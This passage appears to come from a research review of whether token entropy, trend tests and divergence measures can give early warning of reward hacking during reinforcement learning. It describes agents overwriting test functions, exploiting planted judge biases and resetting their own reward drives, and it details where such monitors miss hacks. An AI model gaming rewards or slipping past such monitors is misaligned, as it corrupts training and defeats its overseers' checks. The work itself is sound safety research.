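Two other studies looked for early signs of collapse in a model's outputs. Neither tested whether those signs detect reward hacking.

*RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on small puzzle games and found that they often settled into fixed phrasing, which it calls an "Echo Trap". In the game FrozenLake, the standard deviation of the rewards dropped sharply at step 40, while average reward didn't collapse until step 90. In Sokoban, both collapsed near step 10, so the same signal gave no warning. The paper also recommends monitoring entropy, on the grounds that it should decline steadily during effective learning. On this view, erratic entropy is the warning sign, and an alarm for any decline would go off in every good run.

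Huang and colleagues measured how similarly training pushes on different answers to the same question. For each answer they compute a vector *v*ᵢ, which shows how the answer's log-probability would respond to small changes in the model's logits. Their index is

MEI = ‖Σ *v*ᵢ‖² / Σ ‖*v*ᵢ‖²

The index is about 1 when the vectors point in unrelated directions, and equals the number of answers when all the vectors are identical. Measurements on two models before reinforcement learning gave an alarm threshold of 1.013, three standard deviations above normal. This threshold is very sensitive. With sixteen answers and vectors of equal length, an average cosine similarity of about 0.0009 between answers is enough to reach it.

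In their GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early in training, well before accuracy collapsed. They report the same order with other algorithms and model families. However, every standard method they trained eventually collapsed on their main maths benchmark, so these runs provide little evidence of how often the alarm would go off in a run that stayed healthy.

Entropy falls in some failing agents and rises in others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task. Entropy rose late in training, after reward had levelled off. In one WebShop run, entropy rose sharply and reward then dropped abruptly. Wang's rule requires a decline in entropy, so it could miss a failure like this, and Wang scored it only on ALFWorld runs. The studies also used different models, preliminary training and rewards,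 which may explain why entropy moved in different directions.

### Tests on actual reward hacking

In an older study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether the distribution of a policy's actions can reveal reward hacking. They trained policies of different sizes in simulations of road traffic and a pandemic. In one traffic task, the proxy reward was average speed, while the true objective was a short average commute. The larger policies learned to stop some cars from joining the main road, which kept traffic there moving fast, but the blocked cars never reached their destinations.

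The researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. They then gave a detector a trusted policy and measured how much the other policies' actions differed from the trusted policy's. One measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the average of two policies' action distributions minus the average of their separate entropies.

This comparison can detect changes that entropy misses. Suppose the trusted policy brakes 90 percent of the time and accelerates 10 percent, while the hacking policy does the reverse. Both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so an entropy monitor would not distinguish them. Their mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, which gives a divergence of 0.53 bits.

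Even with this advantage, the results varied widely between tasks. The average divergence had an AUC of 88.9 percent on one traffic task but only 45.2 percent on the pandemic task, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that used the range of a related distance over time had an AUC of 88.1 percent on the pandemic task but only 57.1 percent on one of the traffic tasks. Each detector in the main comparison fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks.

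These detectors compared finished policies, so the study doesn't show how early they would have responded during training. It does show that a change in the distribution of actions can be an unreliable sign of hacking even when there is a trusted policy for comparison, and an entropy monitor uses less information than these detectors did.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) tested average reward, the spread of rewards, and KL divergence from a reference model as ways to detect reward hacking in image generation, but it didn't test entropy. Human experts judged that the model had begun to exploit one of its rewards at step 200. Average reward and spread varied so much between prompts that they were poor guides. KL divergence spiked, but all the rewards changed suddenly at the same time, so the spike couldn't show which one the model was exploiting. The paper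 uses these results to argue for its own detector, so it may emphasize the weaknesses of these simpler statistics.

The closest test of trend monitoring is EleutherAI's attempt to predict which exploits would become common, though it used regression slopes and supervised fine-tuning instead of ranks and reinforcement learning. Four types of exploit never appeared in ordinary samples from the first three checkpoints tested. Yet their estimated probability rose from 1.7 in a trillion at checkpoint 1 to 7 in 100,000 at checkpoint 6, then fell to 9 in 100 million at checkpoint 15, still far above its starting value. A trend in such estimates could in principle give a warning before anyone sees a hack, but three estimates are too few for a rank test, and these did not rise consistently.

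The result also depended on what EleutherAI measured. When it tracked the probability of ready-made exploit solutions instead, the trend predicted no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.45 at the two cut-offs.

No published study appears to test choice entropy as an alarm for reward hacking during a language model's training, or to combine it with a rank-trend alarm. The closest is Wang's rule, which combines token entropy with a limit on an already named behaviour. A new experiment could replace that limit with a trend test, and token entropy with the entropy of the agent's commands. It could start with the five collapsed runs that Wang never scored.

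## How are alarm thresholds set and stress-tested?

A monitor needs a rule for which readings set off the alarm. For entropy, the usual choices are a fixed floor, a drop from the run's starting value, a limit taken from runs known to be clean, and a requirement that low readings last several steps. Many monitors combine two or more of these.

### Fixed floors

A fixed entropy floor requires only a number and a way to measure entropy. rlwatch, a Python library that monitors training metrics and sends alerts, sets the floor at 1.0 by default. It ignores the first 20 steps, then sends a warning after 25 consecutive steps below the floor and a critical alert after 50. According to rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* page, entropy below 1.0 for 50 steps is "always bad", but *Entropy collapse*, the page on the entropy detector, recommends lowering the floor to 0.5 for models that normally run at low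 entropy.

Many models start with entropy below 1.0, the rlwatch default threshold. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives much lower numbers. Verma treats a fall from about 0.4 to under 0.05 as a sign of collapse, and suggests stepping in when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. The book also describes the search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070. Verma counts this as a collapse, even though the agent started at less than half of 0.4 and never got as low as 0.05. If its entropy fell in a straight line, the 0.10 rule would have triggered an alarm at about step 196 of 250. The rlwatch default would have triggered one at step 70 because the agent's entropy was below 1.0 from the start.

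The table applies both floors to that agent, to Verma's best version of it, and to two agents from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

| Agent | Token entropy | Outcome | Below 1.0? | Below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search agent | 0.188, falling to 0.070 | Stopped improving | Yes | Yes, late in the run |
| Fifth search agent | 0.73, falling to 0.64 | Best of its family | Yes | No |
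| ALFWorld agent trained on true observations | 0.04 | Success then rose from 28 to 59% | Yes | Yes |
| ALFWorld agent after its collapse | 0.44 | Solved nothing | Yes | No |

No single floor could separate the two failures from the two successes, because the failures lie between the successes. Verma calls the suggested values "starting points, not universals" and advises reading entropy together with validation scores, since in some runs low entropy accompanied useful learning.

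Before comparing any two of these numbers, a team should check how each one was measured. The rlwatch page doesn't specify whether its floor is in nats or bits. Verma's formula uses natural logarithms and averages over every position in the answers, but other projects measure only one position. Starting entropy also depends on the model. rlwatch's *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)* trains GPT-2, a small model from 2019, whose entropy starts at 4.21. In nats, 4.21 is equivalent to choosing among about 67 equally likely tokens, and 0.188 to choosing among about 1.2. A floor of 1.0 is far below GPT-2's starting entropy but far above a starting entropy of 0.188.

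The same tutorial does little to test its default. It deliberately sets the learning rate far too high, which makes entropy collapse and triggers the alarm. It then suggests repeating the run with a safe learning rate, and calls the absence of an alarm a "no-false-positive guarantee". But the safe rate is 2,000 times lower, so 200 steps may hardly change the model, which would give the monitor little chance to raise a false alarm.

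### Drops from the run's own start

A relative rule compares each reading with an earlier one from the same run, which cancels the unit and many differences between models. Verma's first search agent lost 63 percent of its entropy, and the fifth lost 12 percent between the two values in the table. A cut-off at a 50 percent drop would separate them.

The rule needs a reliable entropy reading from before anything went wrong. It also depends on healthy runs losing less entropy than failing ones, which is often not the case. Cui and colleagues found that most of the fall in entropy comes early in ordinary training, and the standard GRPO run in *SCOPE-RL* lost 83 percent of its entropy. The rule can also miss a rare hack, because entropy rises as the hack begins to spread.

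Some monitors compare each reading with a rolling average of recent steps instead of a baseline from the start of the run. rlwatch's *Detectors* warns that a rolling baseline "silently follows slow drift". Suppose entropy falls by 1 percent at every step and the monitor compares it with the average of the previous 20 steps. Each reading will be about 10 percent below that average, however long the fall continues. After 70 steps entropy would have halved, but a rule that requires a 20 percent drop would not have triggered. Freezing the baseline early in the run avoids this.

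Relative limits also work for specific behaviours. In four of Verma's failed runs, the number of search-and-read steps per question rose sharply about fifteen training steps before the reward fell. Verma therefore recommends an alarm at 1.5 times the normal number, but chose that multiplier from the same runs and calls it a rule of thumb.

### Limits from clean runs

Another approach is to use several training runs known to be free of reward hacking, record the lowest entropy in each, and set the alarm threshold just below the lowest of these values. If the next clean run is comparable to the *n* earlier ones, each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to have the lowest minimum, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(*n* + 1). This limit is 25 percent with three clean runs and 5 percent with nineteen.

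This is the only one of the four rules with a known false-alarm rate, which covers the whole run however often the monitor checks. But nineteen extra training runs are expensive, and a team has to repeat them when it changes the recipe. The team also has to be sure that the runs are clean. If eighteen of them never go below 0.30 and the nineteenth has an unnoticed collapse to 0.05, the threshold will be 0.05 and the alarm will miss a later collapse to 0.06. Using the second-lowest minimum protects against one bad run but doubles the false-alarm rate to 2/(*n* + 1).

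An easier substitute is to set the limit a few standard deviations from normal. Huang and colleagues used three standard deviations, measured before reinforcement learning, and rlwatch uses three for KL divergence. These limits reflect how much readings vary before training or from step to step, but healthy runs may differ from one another by much more.

### Several steps in a row

Requiring low readings to persist filters out single noisy steps but delays the alarm. If the Dark Room alarm had also required 50 consecutive low steps, its lead times of 73 and 53 steps would have shrunk to 23 and 3, and the warning that came 13 steps early would have come 37 steps late.

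The delay can be much longer than the rule suggests, because one reading above the floor resets the count. Suppose entropy has collapsed, but noise lifts one reading in twenty back above the floor. A rule that needs 50 low readings in a row will then take about 240 steps to go off on average, while one that needs ten will take about 13. A rule that needs 45 low readings out of the last 50 is much less sensitive to this noise.

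The reward-drift detector in rlwatch has the same weakness. It sends a warning when the average reward moves in one direction for 50 consecutive steps and changes by more than 0.1 in total. If the reward rose at nine steps out of ten, any given stretch of 50 steps would have only a 0.5 percent chance of qualifying. A rank-trend test would easily detect the trend despite the reversals. According to the rlwatch documentation, the detector also can't distinguish hacking from legitimate learning, so it never sends a critical alert.

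That problem applies to every persistence rule, because waiting removes noise but not the effects of honest learning.

### An entropy screen for over-trained models

The most detailed test of entropy thresholds concerns lost exploration, not reward hacking. In the ICML workshop paper *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) asked which saved copy of a model is the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Teams usually train a model on worked examples first and keep the copy that solves the most problems. If this training goes on too long, the model may give nearly the same answer every time, which leaves GRPO with little to compare.

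They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved five copies, after between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. Each copy then went through 400 steps of GRPO with eight answers per group. They repeated the experiment with three seeds and proposed two rules:

- Before reinforcement learning, flag a copy if its token entropy is below 0.18 nats.
- At step 150, stop the run if entropy has fallen by more than 50 percent since step 10.

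Rejecting a copy before reinforcement learning saves all of that run's compute, and stopping a flagged run at step 150 of 400 saves 62.5 percent of it. The second rule flags two of the five copies, so applying it alone would save 25 percent of the compute across all five runs.

In the table, pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten answers to a problem is correct. The entropy columns come from one seed, while the scores are averages over three seeds. The final scores use 128 answers per problem, and the peak scores use 20.

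| Passes through the data | Entropy before RL (nats) | Drop, steps 10–150 | Peak pass@10 during RL | Final pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | 0.481 | 0.553 |

Both rules correctly flag the last copy, which was the worst. But the first rule also flags the copy with 1.9 passes, which had the best final score, and neither flags the one with 3.8 passes, which was second worst on both measures. Moving the thresholds can't fix this, because the copy with 3.8 passes started with more entropy than the one with 1.9 and lost less of it. Any cut-off that flagged the copy with 3.8 passes would also flag the one with 1.9.

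Aphale and Liu report that their diagnostic raises final pass@10 by 0.090, which is the difference between the copies with 1.9 and 5.8 passes. But their screen flags the copy with 1.9 passes. Choosing the copy with the highest entropy would have raised the score by 0.044. In their conference slides, Aphale and Liu also claim that entropy predicts the result better than pass@1, the share of single answers that are correct. The rank correlations were +0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for pass@1, so pass@1 was the slightly stronger predictor, though its correlation was negative. Both correlations may just reflect how long the first stage of training lasted.

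The researchers say that the exact cut-offs apply only to the Qwen models, but that the ordering, with lower entropy predicting worse results, should carry over. Their second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, doesn't clearly support that ordering. All four of its copies improved with reinforcement learning, and the one with the highest entropy, 0.399 nats, had the lowest final score, although the scores were close. The copy with the lowest entropy averaged 0.185 nats, just above the threshold. Its three seeds spanned 0.044 nats, so at least one was at 0.170 or lower. The screen would have flagged that seed, even though the copy improved on average.

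The two rules also measure entropy differently. Both use only the first generated token, but the screen averages over 40 problems, while the step-150 rule takes the lowest of five values. For the copy with 1.0 passes, the first measure was 0.227 nats before training and the second was 0.078 nats at step 10. A team that compared these two figures would see a 66 percent drop and stop the best run in the peak column.

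Another threshold in the paper comes from mathematics instead of calibration. When rewards are either full or zero, a group of eight answers teaches GRPO nothing if all eight succeed or all eight fail. If each answer succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is

(1 − *p*)⁸ + *p*⁸

The share of groups that carry no signal exceeds one half when the success rate *p* is below 8.3 percent. In the run that started from the most heavily trained copy, *p* fell to 2 percent by step 200, and about 85 percent of groups then carried no signal. The 8.3 percent threshold doesn't depend on the model, but it can't detect a hack that passes the tests, because such a hack raises *p*. The formula is symmetric, so most groups also carry no signal once *p* passes 91.7 percent, whether or not the answers are honest.

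### Deciding when a hack began

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit procedure for determining when a hack begins. In rubric-based training, a language model judge scores open-ended answers against a list of criteria. The researchers planted a known bias by adding 0.5 to the score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as the answer praising itself. They recorded the original score separately so they could see the hack develop.

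They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight settings, and the model learned to hack in six. For each of these runs they tracked two signals:

- the average gap between the biased score and the original score;
- the share of top-scoring answers that showed the planted feature, according to fixed text patterns.

The procedure smooths both signals over five steps and pairs each of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four share thresholds (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent). Each of the twelve pairs gives a candidate onset, the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. The most common candidate becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

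The two signals are less independent than they look, because both measure how common the shortcut is. The gap is always 0.5 times the share of answers in which the second judge finds the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means the judge found it in 20 percent of answers. Neither signal requires the original score to fall, so an onset defined this way marks the spread of a behaviour, which may come before or after any harm to quality.

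Wang and colleagues used these onsets to test detectors that used the training log but not the original scores. The best detector was a language-model agent that searched the log for a suspicious pattern and then narrowed down when the pattern began.

| Task and planted bias | Reference onset | Range | Agent's estimate | Error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | +4 |
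| Instructions, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | +16 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | +82 |
| Medical advice, favoured words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | −5 |
| Medical advice, friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | +7 |
| Medical advice, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | −6 |

The errors total 120 steps, and 82 of those come from the fixed-format run, where the shortcut spread slowly and the onset is uncertain by 142 steps. The total error is only 11 steps when measured from the edge of each range. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had total errors of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. Two simpler monitors, which judged a few sampled answers at a time, missed three of the six hacks.

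An alarm at step 350 of the fixed-format run would have come 49 steps after the reference onset but 93 steps before the latest candidate onset. Because the lead time depends on which onset is used, a study should report the full range of lead times across the candidate onsets.

These results don't measure early warning, because the detectors had access to the log of the entire run, including what happened after the onset. Even the smoothing of the reference signals uses two later steps. The comparison also covers only the six runs with reward hacking, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

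### Checking again and again

A live monitor checks its rule many times, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each look, and a team looks 20 times, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

This figure assumes that the looks are independent. Successive looks share most of their data, which usually lowers the figure, but autocorrelation can push the false-alarm rate of each look above 5 percent. False alarms also accumulate under stricter limits when runs are longer. If readings follow a normal curve, a limit of three standard deviations has a false-alarm rate of about 0.13 percent per look, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 400 independent looks is 42 percent.

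The simplest correction divides the allowed error by the number of looks. To keep the total at or below 5 percent over 20 looks, each test must use a 0.25 percent level, which delays the alarm. In the earlier example of a rank-trend test on eight checkpoints, the trend passed the 5 percent level at the sixth checkpoint, when 9 percent of answers were hacks. It would not pass the 0.25 percent level until the eighth, when 45 percent of answers were hacks.

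Tracking more behaviours also increases false alarms, since testing 50 unrelated behaviours once at the 5 percent level produces 2.5 on average. A more direct check is to run the complete monitor, with every look and every behaviour, on clean training runs and count how many trigger an alarm.

### A stress test

The first step is to freeze the alarm rule before the test runs begin. The rule includes the threshold, window, list of labels, baseline steps and definition of onset, and changing any of them afterwards can turn a miss into a success. The Dark Room preprint froze its rule before scoring it. Aphale and Liu chose their cut-offs using the same Qwen runs they used to illustrate them, so those runs are not an independent test.

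The test also needs control runs with the same model, prompts and training recipe, but with the loophole closed. For the LeetCode hack, the environment would ignore any `run_tests()` that the model writes. Some controls should learn quickly, since fast learning without hacking is most likely to look like a collapse. Wang and colleagues already have suitable runs, because they trained models without the planted bias, and in two of their eight settings the bias was present but the model never exploited it.

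Next, the team should vary the threshold and window and report the result for every combination, as with the twelve threshold pairs for onset. If the monitor works with a 20-step window but fails with 15 or 25, its success was probably luck. This check can also show that no threshold will work, as it does for the copies with 1.9 and 3.8 passes.

Injecting hacks at known rates shows how common a hack must be before the alarm goes off. The method that takes the least compute is to replace some logged answers from an honest run with hacks. Suppose the honest answers are split equally among four methods, and the hack has its own label.

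| Share of hacks injected | Entropy with five labels (bits) | Entropy with two labels, hack or honest (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 2.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.77 | 0.97 |
| 85% | 0.91 | 0.61 |

With five labels, an alarm set for a 10 percent drop in entropy goes off when hacks reach about 59 percent of answers, and one set for a 50 percent drop goes off at about 83 percent. Merging the honest methods into one label makes the starting entropy zero, so a percentage drop is undefined. The team should therefore recompute the results with finer and coarser categories, and treat an alarm that works with only one grouping as unproven.

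A rank-trend monitor needs to be tested with two kinds of injected hacks. A slowly rising hack rate should set it off, but a constant rate of 5 percent should not, because it has no trend. The second test shows the team that the monitor will miss a hack that was already established when the run began.

Edited logs can test the measurement but not the training process, because real training also changes the honest answers. To test the training process, a team has to plant a loophole and let the model find it. Wang and colleagues set the bonus for the planted feature to 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger bonus led the model to the shortcut sooner, but in the fixed-format run the shortcut took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 percent at every bonus size. Varying the bonus may therefore not produce both fast and slow hacks, so the team should also plant loopholes that differ in how hard they are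 to exploit.

### How many runs are enough?

Perfect results from a few runs are compatible with a poor monitor. The Dark Room alarm caught three collapses out of three. If its true detection rate were *q*, the chance of three successes would be *q*³. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5 percent:

*q* = 0.025^(1/3) = 0.29

The monitor might therefore catch only 29 percent of similar collapses. It also raised one alarm in eleven healthy runs, or 9 percent. The upper end of that interval is the false-alarm rate *f* at which one or no alarms in eleven runs would have a chance of 2.5 percent:

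(1 − *f*)¹¹ + 11*f*(1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.025

This gives *f* = 0.41. Leaving out the two healthy runs that helped shape the rule raises it to 0.48. The same method gives a lower bound of 54 percent on the detection rate for the agent that found all six planted biases. For the single clean run in the rlwatch tutorial, it gives an upper bound of 97.5 percent on the false-alarm rate.

These rates affect what share of alarms are real. Suppose hacking occurs in a quarter of runs, as in the first Countdown-Code experiment. If the monitor detects every hacking run and raises false alarms in 9 percent of clean runs, 79 percent of its alarms are real. If it detects 29 percent of hacking runs and raises false alarms in 41 percent of clean runs, only 19 percent are real, so a run that sets off the alarm is less likely to be hacking than an average run.

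The intervals are also valid only if the test runs are independent examples of the runs the monitor will check. The three Dark Room collapses were too similar to count as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

A monitor would have to detect 36 out of 36 hacks to show that it catches at least 90 percent of them, and stay silent in 72 out of 72 clean runs to show that it raises false alarms in no more than 5 percent. Those 108 runs would take nine hours at five minutes each, which is how long the rlwatch tutorial takes on an ordinary processor. A monitor that passed on GPT-2 would still have to pass on larger models.

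## Which hacks does entropy miss, and which honest runs look like hacking?

A better threshold or more test runs can help an entropy monitor only if entropy differs between hacking and honest runs. In some cases entropy doesn't differ, and in others the honest runs are the ones with low entropy.

### Varied answers that ignore the prompt

In the earlier example, an agent that used a calculator for every sum and a search engine for every fact had a within-prompt entropy of zero and a pooled entropy of 1 bit. If training made it pick a tool at random instead, the within-prompt entropy would rise to 1 bit and the pooled entropy would stay the same. The agent's choice of tool would no longer depend on its task, but only the mutual information, which is the gap between the two entropies, would fall, from 1 bit to zero.

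In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues report this pattern, template collapse, in the written reasoning of agents trained on puzzles and maths problems. In most experiments, they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for up to 400 steps. Without a remedy, the reasoning became less dependent on the prompt early in training, while entropy rose sharply. The success rate fell only later.

Reasoning is too varied to count like labelled choices, so the researchers used a matching test to measure how much it depends on the prompt. For each piece of reasoning, they computed how likely the model would be to write it after each prompt in the batch, then checked whether the likelihood was highest for the prompt that produced it. If the reasoning fits every prompt equally well, the test identifies the right prompt only by chance, which is one time in eight for the eight prompts in a typical training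 step.

A finer measure uses the probabilities themselves. For reasoning Z written in response to prompt X, in a batch of P prompts, it is

ln *p*(Z | X) − ln((1/P) Σⱼ *p*(Z | Xⱼ))

averaged over all the samples and, in most versions, divided by the length of the reasoning. The result is near zero when the prompt makes no difference. Before dividing by length, it can't exceed ln P, because the average in the second term includes the true prompt. With eight prompts the limit is 2.08 nats, and reasoning that clearly identifies its prompt reaches it. Copying one number from the question might be enough. A model that restated each programming problem and then overwrote the test function could therefore score as highly as a model that solved the problem.

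The researchers compared these measures with entropy across runs that used different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and prompt-filtering rules. The best measure had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, while entropy's correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14, which made entropy close to useless as a guide to performance in these runs. The +0.39 correlation is also modest, and some of it may come from the filtering, which raised both success and dependence on the prompt.

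A more controlled experiment used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers split the prompts into quarters by how much the reward varied between attempts at the same prompt, then did a separate training run on each quarter.

| Prompts used | Success | Dependence on the prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
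| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Between the second quarter and the last, success fell by almost half and entropy rose. Dependence on the prompt fell throughout, as the researchers predicted. However, it can also fall when success improves. In another of their Sokoban experiments, they kept every prompt but trained only on the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, while the measure of dependence on the prompt fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

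Their explanation for template collapse starts with prompts where every attempt earns about the same reward. The reward then gives the update almost no direction, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus still affect it, regardless of the prompt's content. An entropy bonus can keep the reasoning varied even as the reasoning loses its connection to the prompt.

The reward also stops varying once a hack has taken over. If every answer in the LeetCode example overwrites the tests, every answer earns 3.5 points. An entropy bonus could then make the answers more varied in ways that don't affect the reward, so entropy might recover while the hack remained. This is an inference, because *RAGEN-2* tested whether answers stopped depending on the prompt, not whether the model was reward hacking.

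Some evidence suggests that the two go together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by a different team of Wang and colleagues, describes experiments in which a model's final-layer activations shrank as it began to hack its reward. The survey interprets this as a sign that the model was discarding the user's input in favour of a template that scored well.

### Hacking without narrowing

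A reward can also be so easy to collect that a nearly random policy gets most of it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built such a case using small neural networks in a grid world. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 moves. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, it earns reward for relieving three "needs", which grow with every move: to see a new view, to pick something up and to open a door. If *h*ₖ is the level of need *k*, the agent's total drive is

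D = Σ *h*ₖ²

and each move earns the amount by which D falls. Every need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. The rewards from successive moves cancel in the same way as Wang's prediction rewards in the Dark Room study, so the agent can never earn more than 0.75 per game from relief.

In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent a way to tamper with this reward. One of its seven actions, which normally does nothing, reset all three needs to zero. An agent acting at random would use it about once every seven moves. If needs grow by 1/160 per move, each would reach only about 0.044 between resets, and D would be about 0.006. The agent would get nearly all the available relief without preferring the reset action. Metoyer suggests that this partly explains why the agents didn't learn the task, but didn't test it.

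The main experiment used two growth rates, each with and without advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages within each batch. Each combination had 20 seeds with the reset action and the same 20 without it. The entropies are medians over the last tenth of training, in nats. The maximum entropy for seven actions is ln 7 = 1.946.

| Growth per move, normalisation | Solved, with reset | Entropy, with reset | Solved, without reset | Entropy, without reset |
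|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160, on | 1 of 20 | 1.878 | 20 of 20 | 0.067 |
| 1/160, off | 0 of 20 | 1.935 | 20 of 20 | 1.138 |
| 1/40, on | 1 of 20 | 1.844 | 11 of 20 | 0.290 |
| 1/40, off | 0 of 20 | 1.934 | 20 of 20 | 0.598 |

Entropy was higher with tampering in every row. Metoyer had registered this prediction after the runs finished but before testing it. A one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, gave a p-value of 7.3 × 10⁻¹² for each row. This is the smallest value the test can produce with two groups of 20 runs, so every run with the reset action had higher entropy than every matching run without it.

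An alarm for low entropy would therefore have flagged the wrong runs. If it went off when final entropy was below half the maximum, it would have flagged none of the 80 runs with the reset action, but at least half of the runs in three of the four groups without it. Only two of the 80 agents with the reset action solved the task, and they had the two lowest entropies of the 80.

These agents hadn't learned to tamper efficiently, so their varied behaviour doesn't show that skilled hackers would also stay varied. In the first row they used the reset action for 6 percent of their moves, less than the 14 percent expected by chance. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task and their policies stayed diffuse. Their total reward was also less than half of what a solution would have earned, so the problem would have been visible in the reward curve. The training included a small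 entropy bonus, and Metoyer didn't test whether the result depended on its size.

The third row doesn't compare hacking with honest behaviour, because nine of the 20 runs without the reset action exploited the reward in another way. Those agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key to relieve one need. The median of 0.290 covers both them and the eleven agents that solved the task.

Final entropy also doesn't show earlier changes. In the third row, the median share of moves spent on the reset action was 71 percent a tenth of the way through training, and later settled at 27 percent. When one of seven actions accounts for 71 percent of moves, average entropy cannot exceed 1.12 nats, so these agents did narrow their choices for a while. A team would have needed the whole curve to see this, and the fall was still smaller than in most of the honest runs.

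Tracking the reset action specifically would have helped a little. In all seven runs where Metoyer could time both events, the action's share rose clearly above chance before success declined. But the share also rose in 56 runs where success did not decline, usually because the agent had never learned the task. Those 56 include the only two runs that solved the task. A rank-trend test over a whole run like those in the third row could also miss the behaviour, because the reset action's share was lower at the end of those runs than near the start.

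### Honest work that narrows

The best honest agents in Metoyer's experiment ended with about 3 percent of the maximum entropy because they had learned a short route to the goal and took it almost every time. The same consistency caused one of the false alarms in the Dark Room study. The entropy of honest agents also depended heavily on the training settings. All 20 agents in the second row solved the task, with a median entropy 17 times as high as in the first row.

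Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, asked whether logs from a trusted model can show if a new model is hacking or has merely changed. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right position and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. Roussel used a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and a closed list of 156 words, so Roussel could compute the exact probability of every guess. The proxy reward in the final hacking experiments gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly.

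Roussel first tried to make hacking emerge through GRPO and failed seven times. At first the loophole added too little reward. When the reward was averaged over the guesses in a game, chasing yellow tiles could earn only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than solving normally. Two of these runs instead made the model better at Wordle, raising the share of games it solved from 57.5 percent to 66.5 percent in one and 68 percent in the other.

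Summing the reward over all guesses favoured long games and raised the advantage to about 1.2 points, but no lasting hack appeared, even without the KL penalty. In one run, the average game lengthened to 5.38 and then 6 guesses, which Roussel took as hacking, but by the end it was down to 3.75. Each of these averages could come from a single group of eight games that shared one secret word, so some of the rise and fall may reflect how hard the words were. Roussel thinks the model stayed close to honest solving because it was already good enough at Wordle and GRPO sampled enough normal play.

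Roussel then produced hackers by training the model to imitate a scripted player that chased yellow tiles. One solved more games than the starting model, 64.5 percent compared with 53 percent, but took longer to solve them. Its proxy reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527 while its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

The alarm in this study measures how far a new model has moved from the trusted one. For each of 2,000 logged games, it divides the probability of the new model making the same guesses by the probability under the policy that produced the log. These ratios are the weights *w*ᵢ. Their effective sample size, as a share of the *n* logged games, is usually computed as

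(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σ *w*ᵢ²)

The measure is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to zero when a few games have nearly all the weight. The alarm goes off below 0.05, when the log is worth fewer than 100 games for judging the new model. The measure differs from choice entropy but has the same problem, because honest learning also moves a model away from its earlier behaviour.

| New model | True score | Effective sample size | Alarm | Guesses the trusted model almost never makes |
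|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign change of training settings | About the same | 0.64 | No | 5% |
| Failed hacking attempt | About the same | 0.48 | No | 2% |
| Honest improver | Much higher | 0.03 | Yes | 1% |
| Degraded player | Lower | 0.12 | No | 12% |
| Three hackers | Lower | 0.00 | Yes | 15–16% |

The alarm went off for all three hackers, but also for the honest improver, which had the highest true score. It didn't go off for the degraded player. The results come from a single seed. Every hacker also learned from a scripted player, so a hack that emerged through reinforcement learning might look different.

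To check whether the alarm was responding only to distance, Roussel looked for a benign model about as far from the trusted one as the best-solving hacker. Roussel produced one by lowering the sampling temperature of the benign model in the first row to 0.8. This raises each word's probability to the power 1.25 and rescales the results, which narrows the model's choices without further training. The narrowing alone made the model better at the real task, raising its solve rate from 55 to 69 percent and its true score from 0.255 to 0.347.

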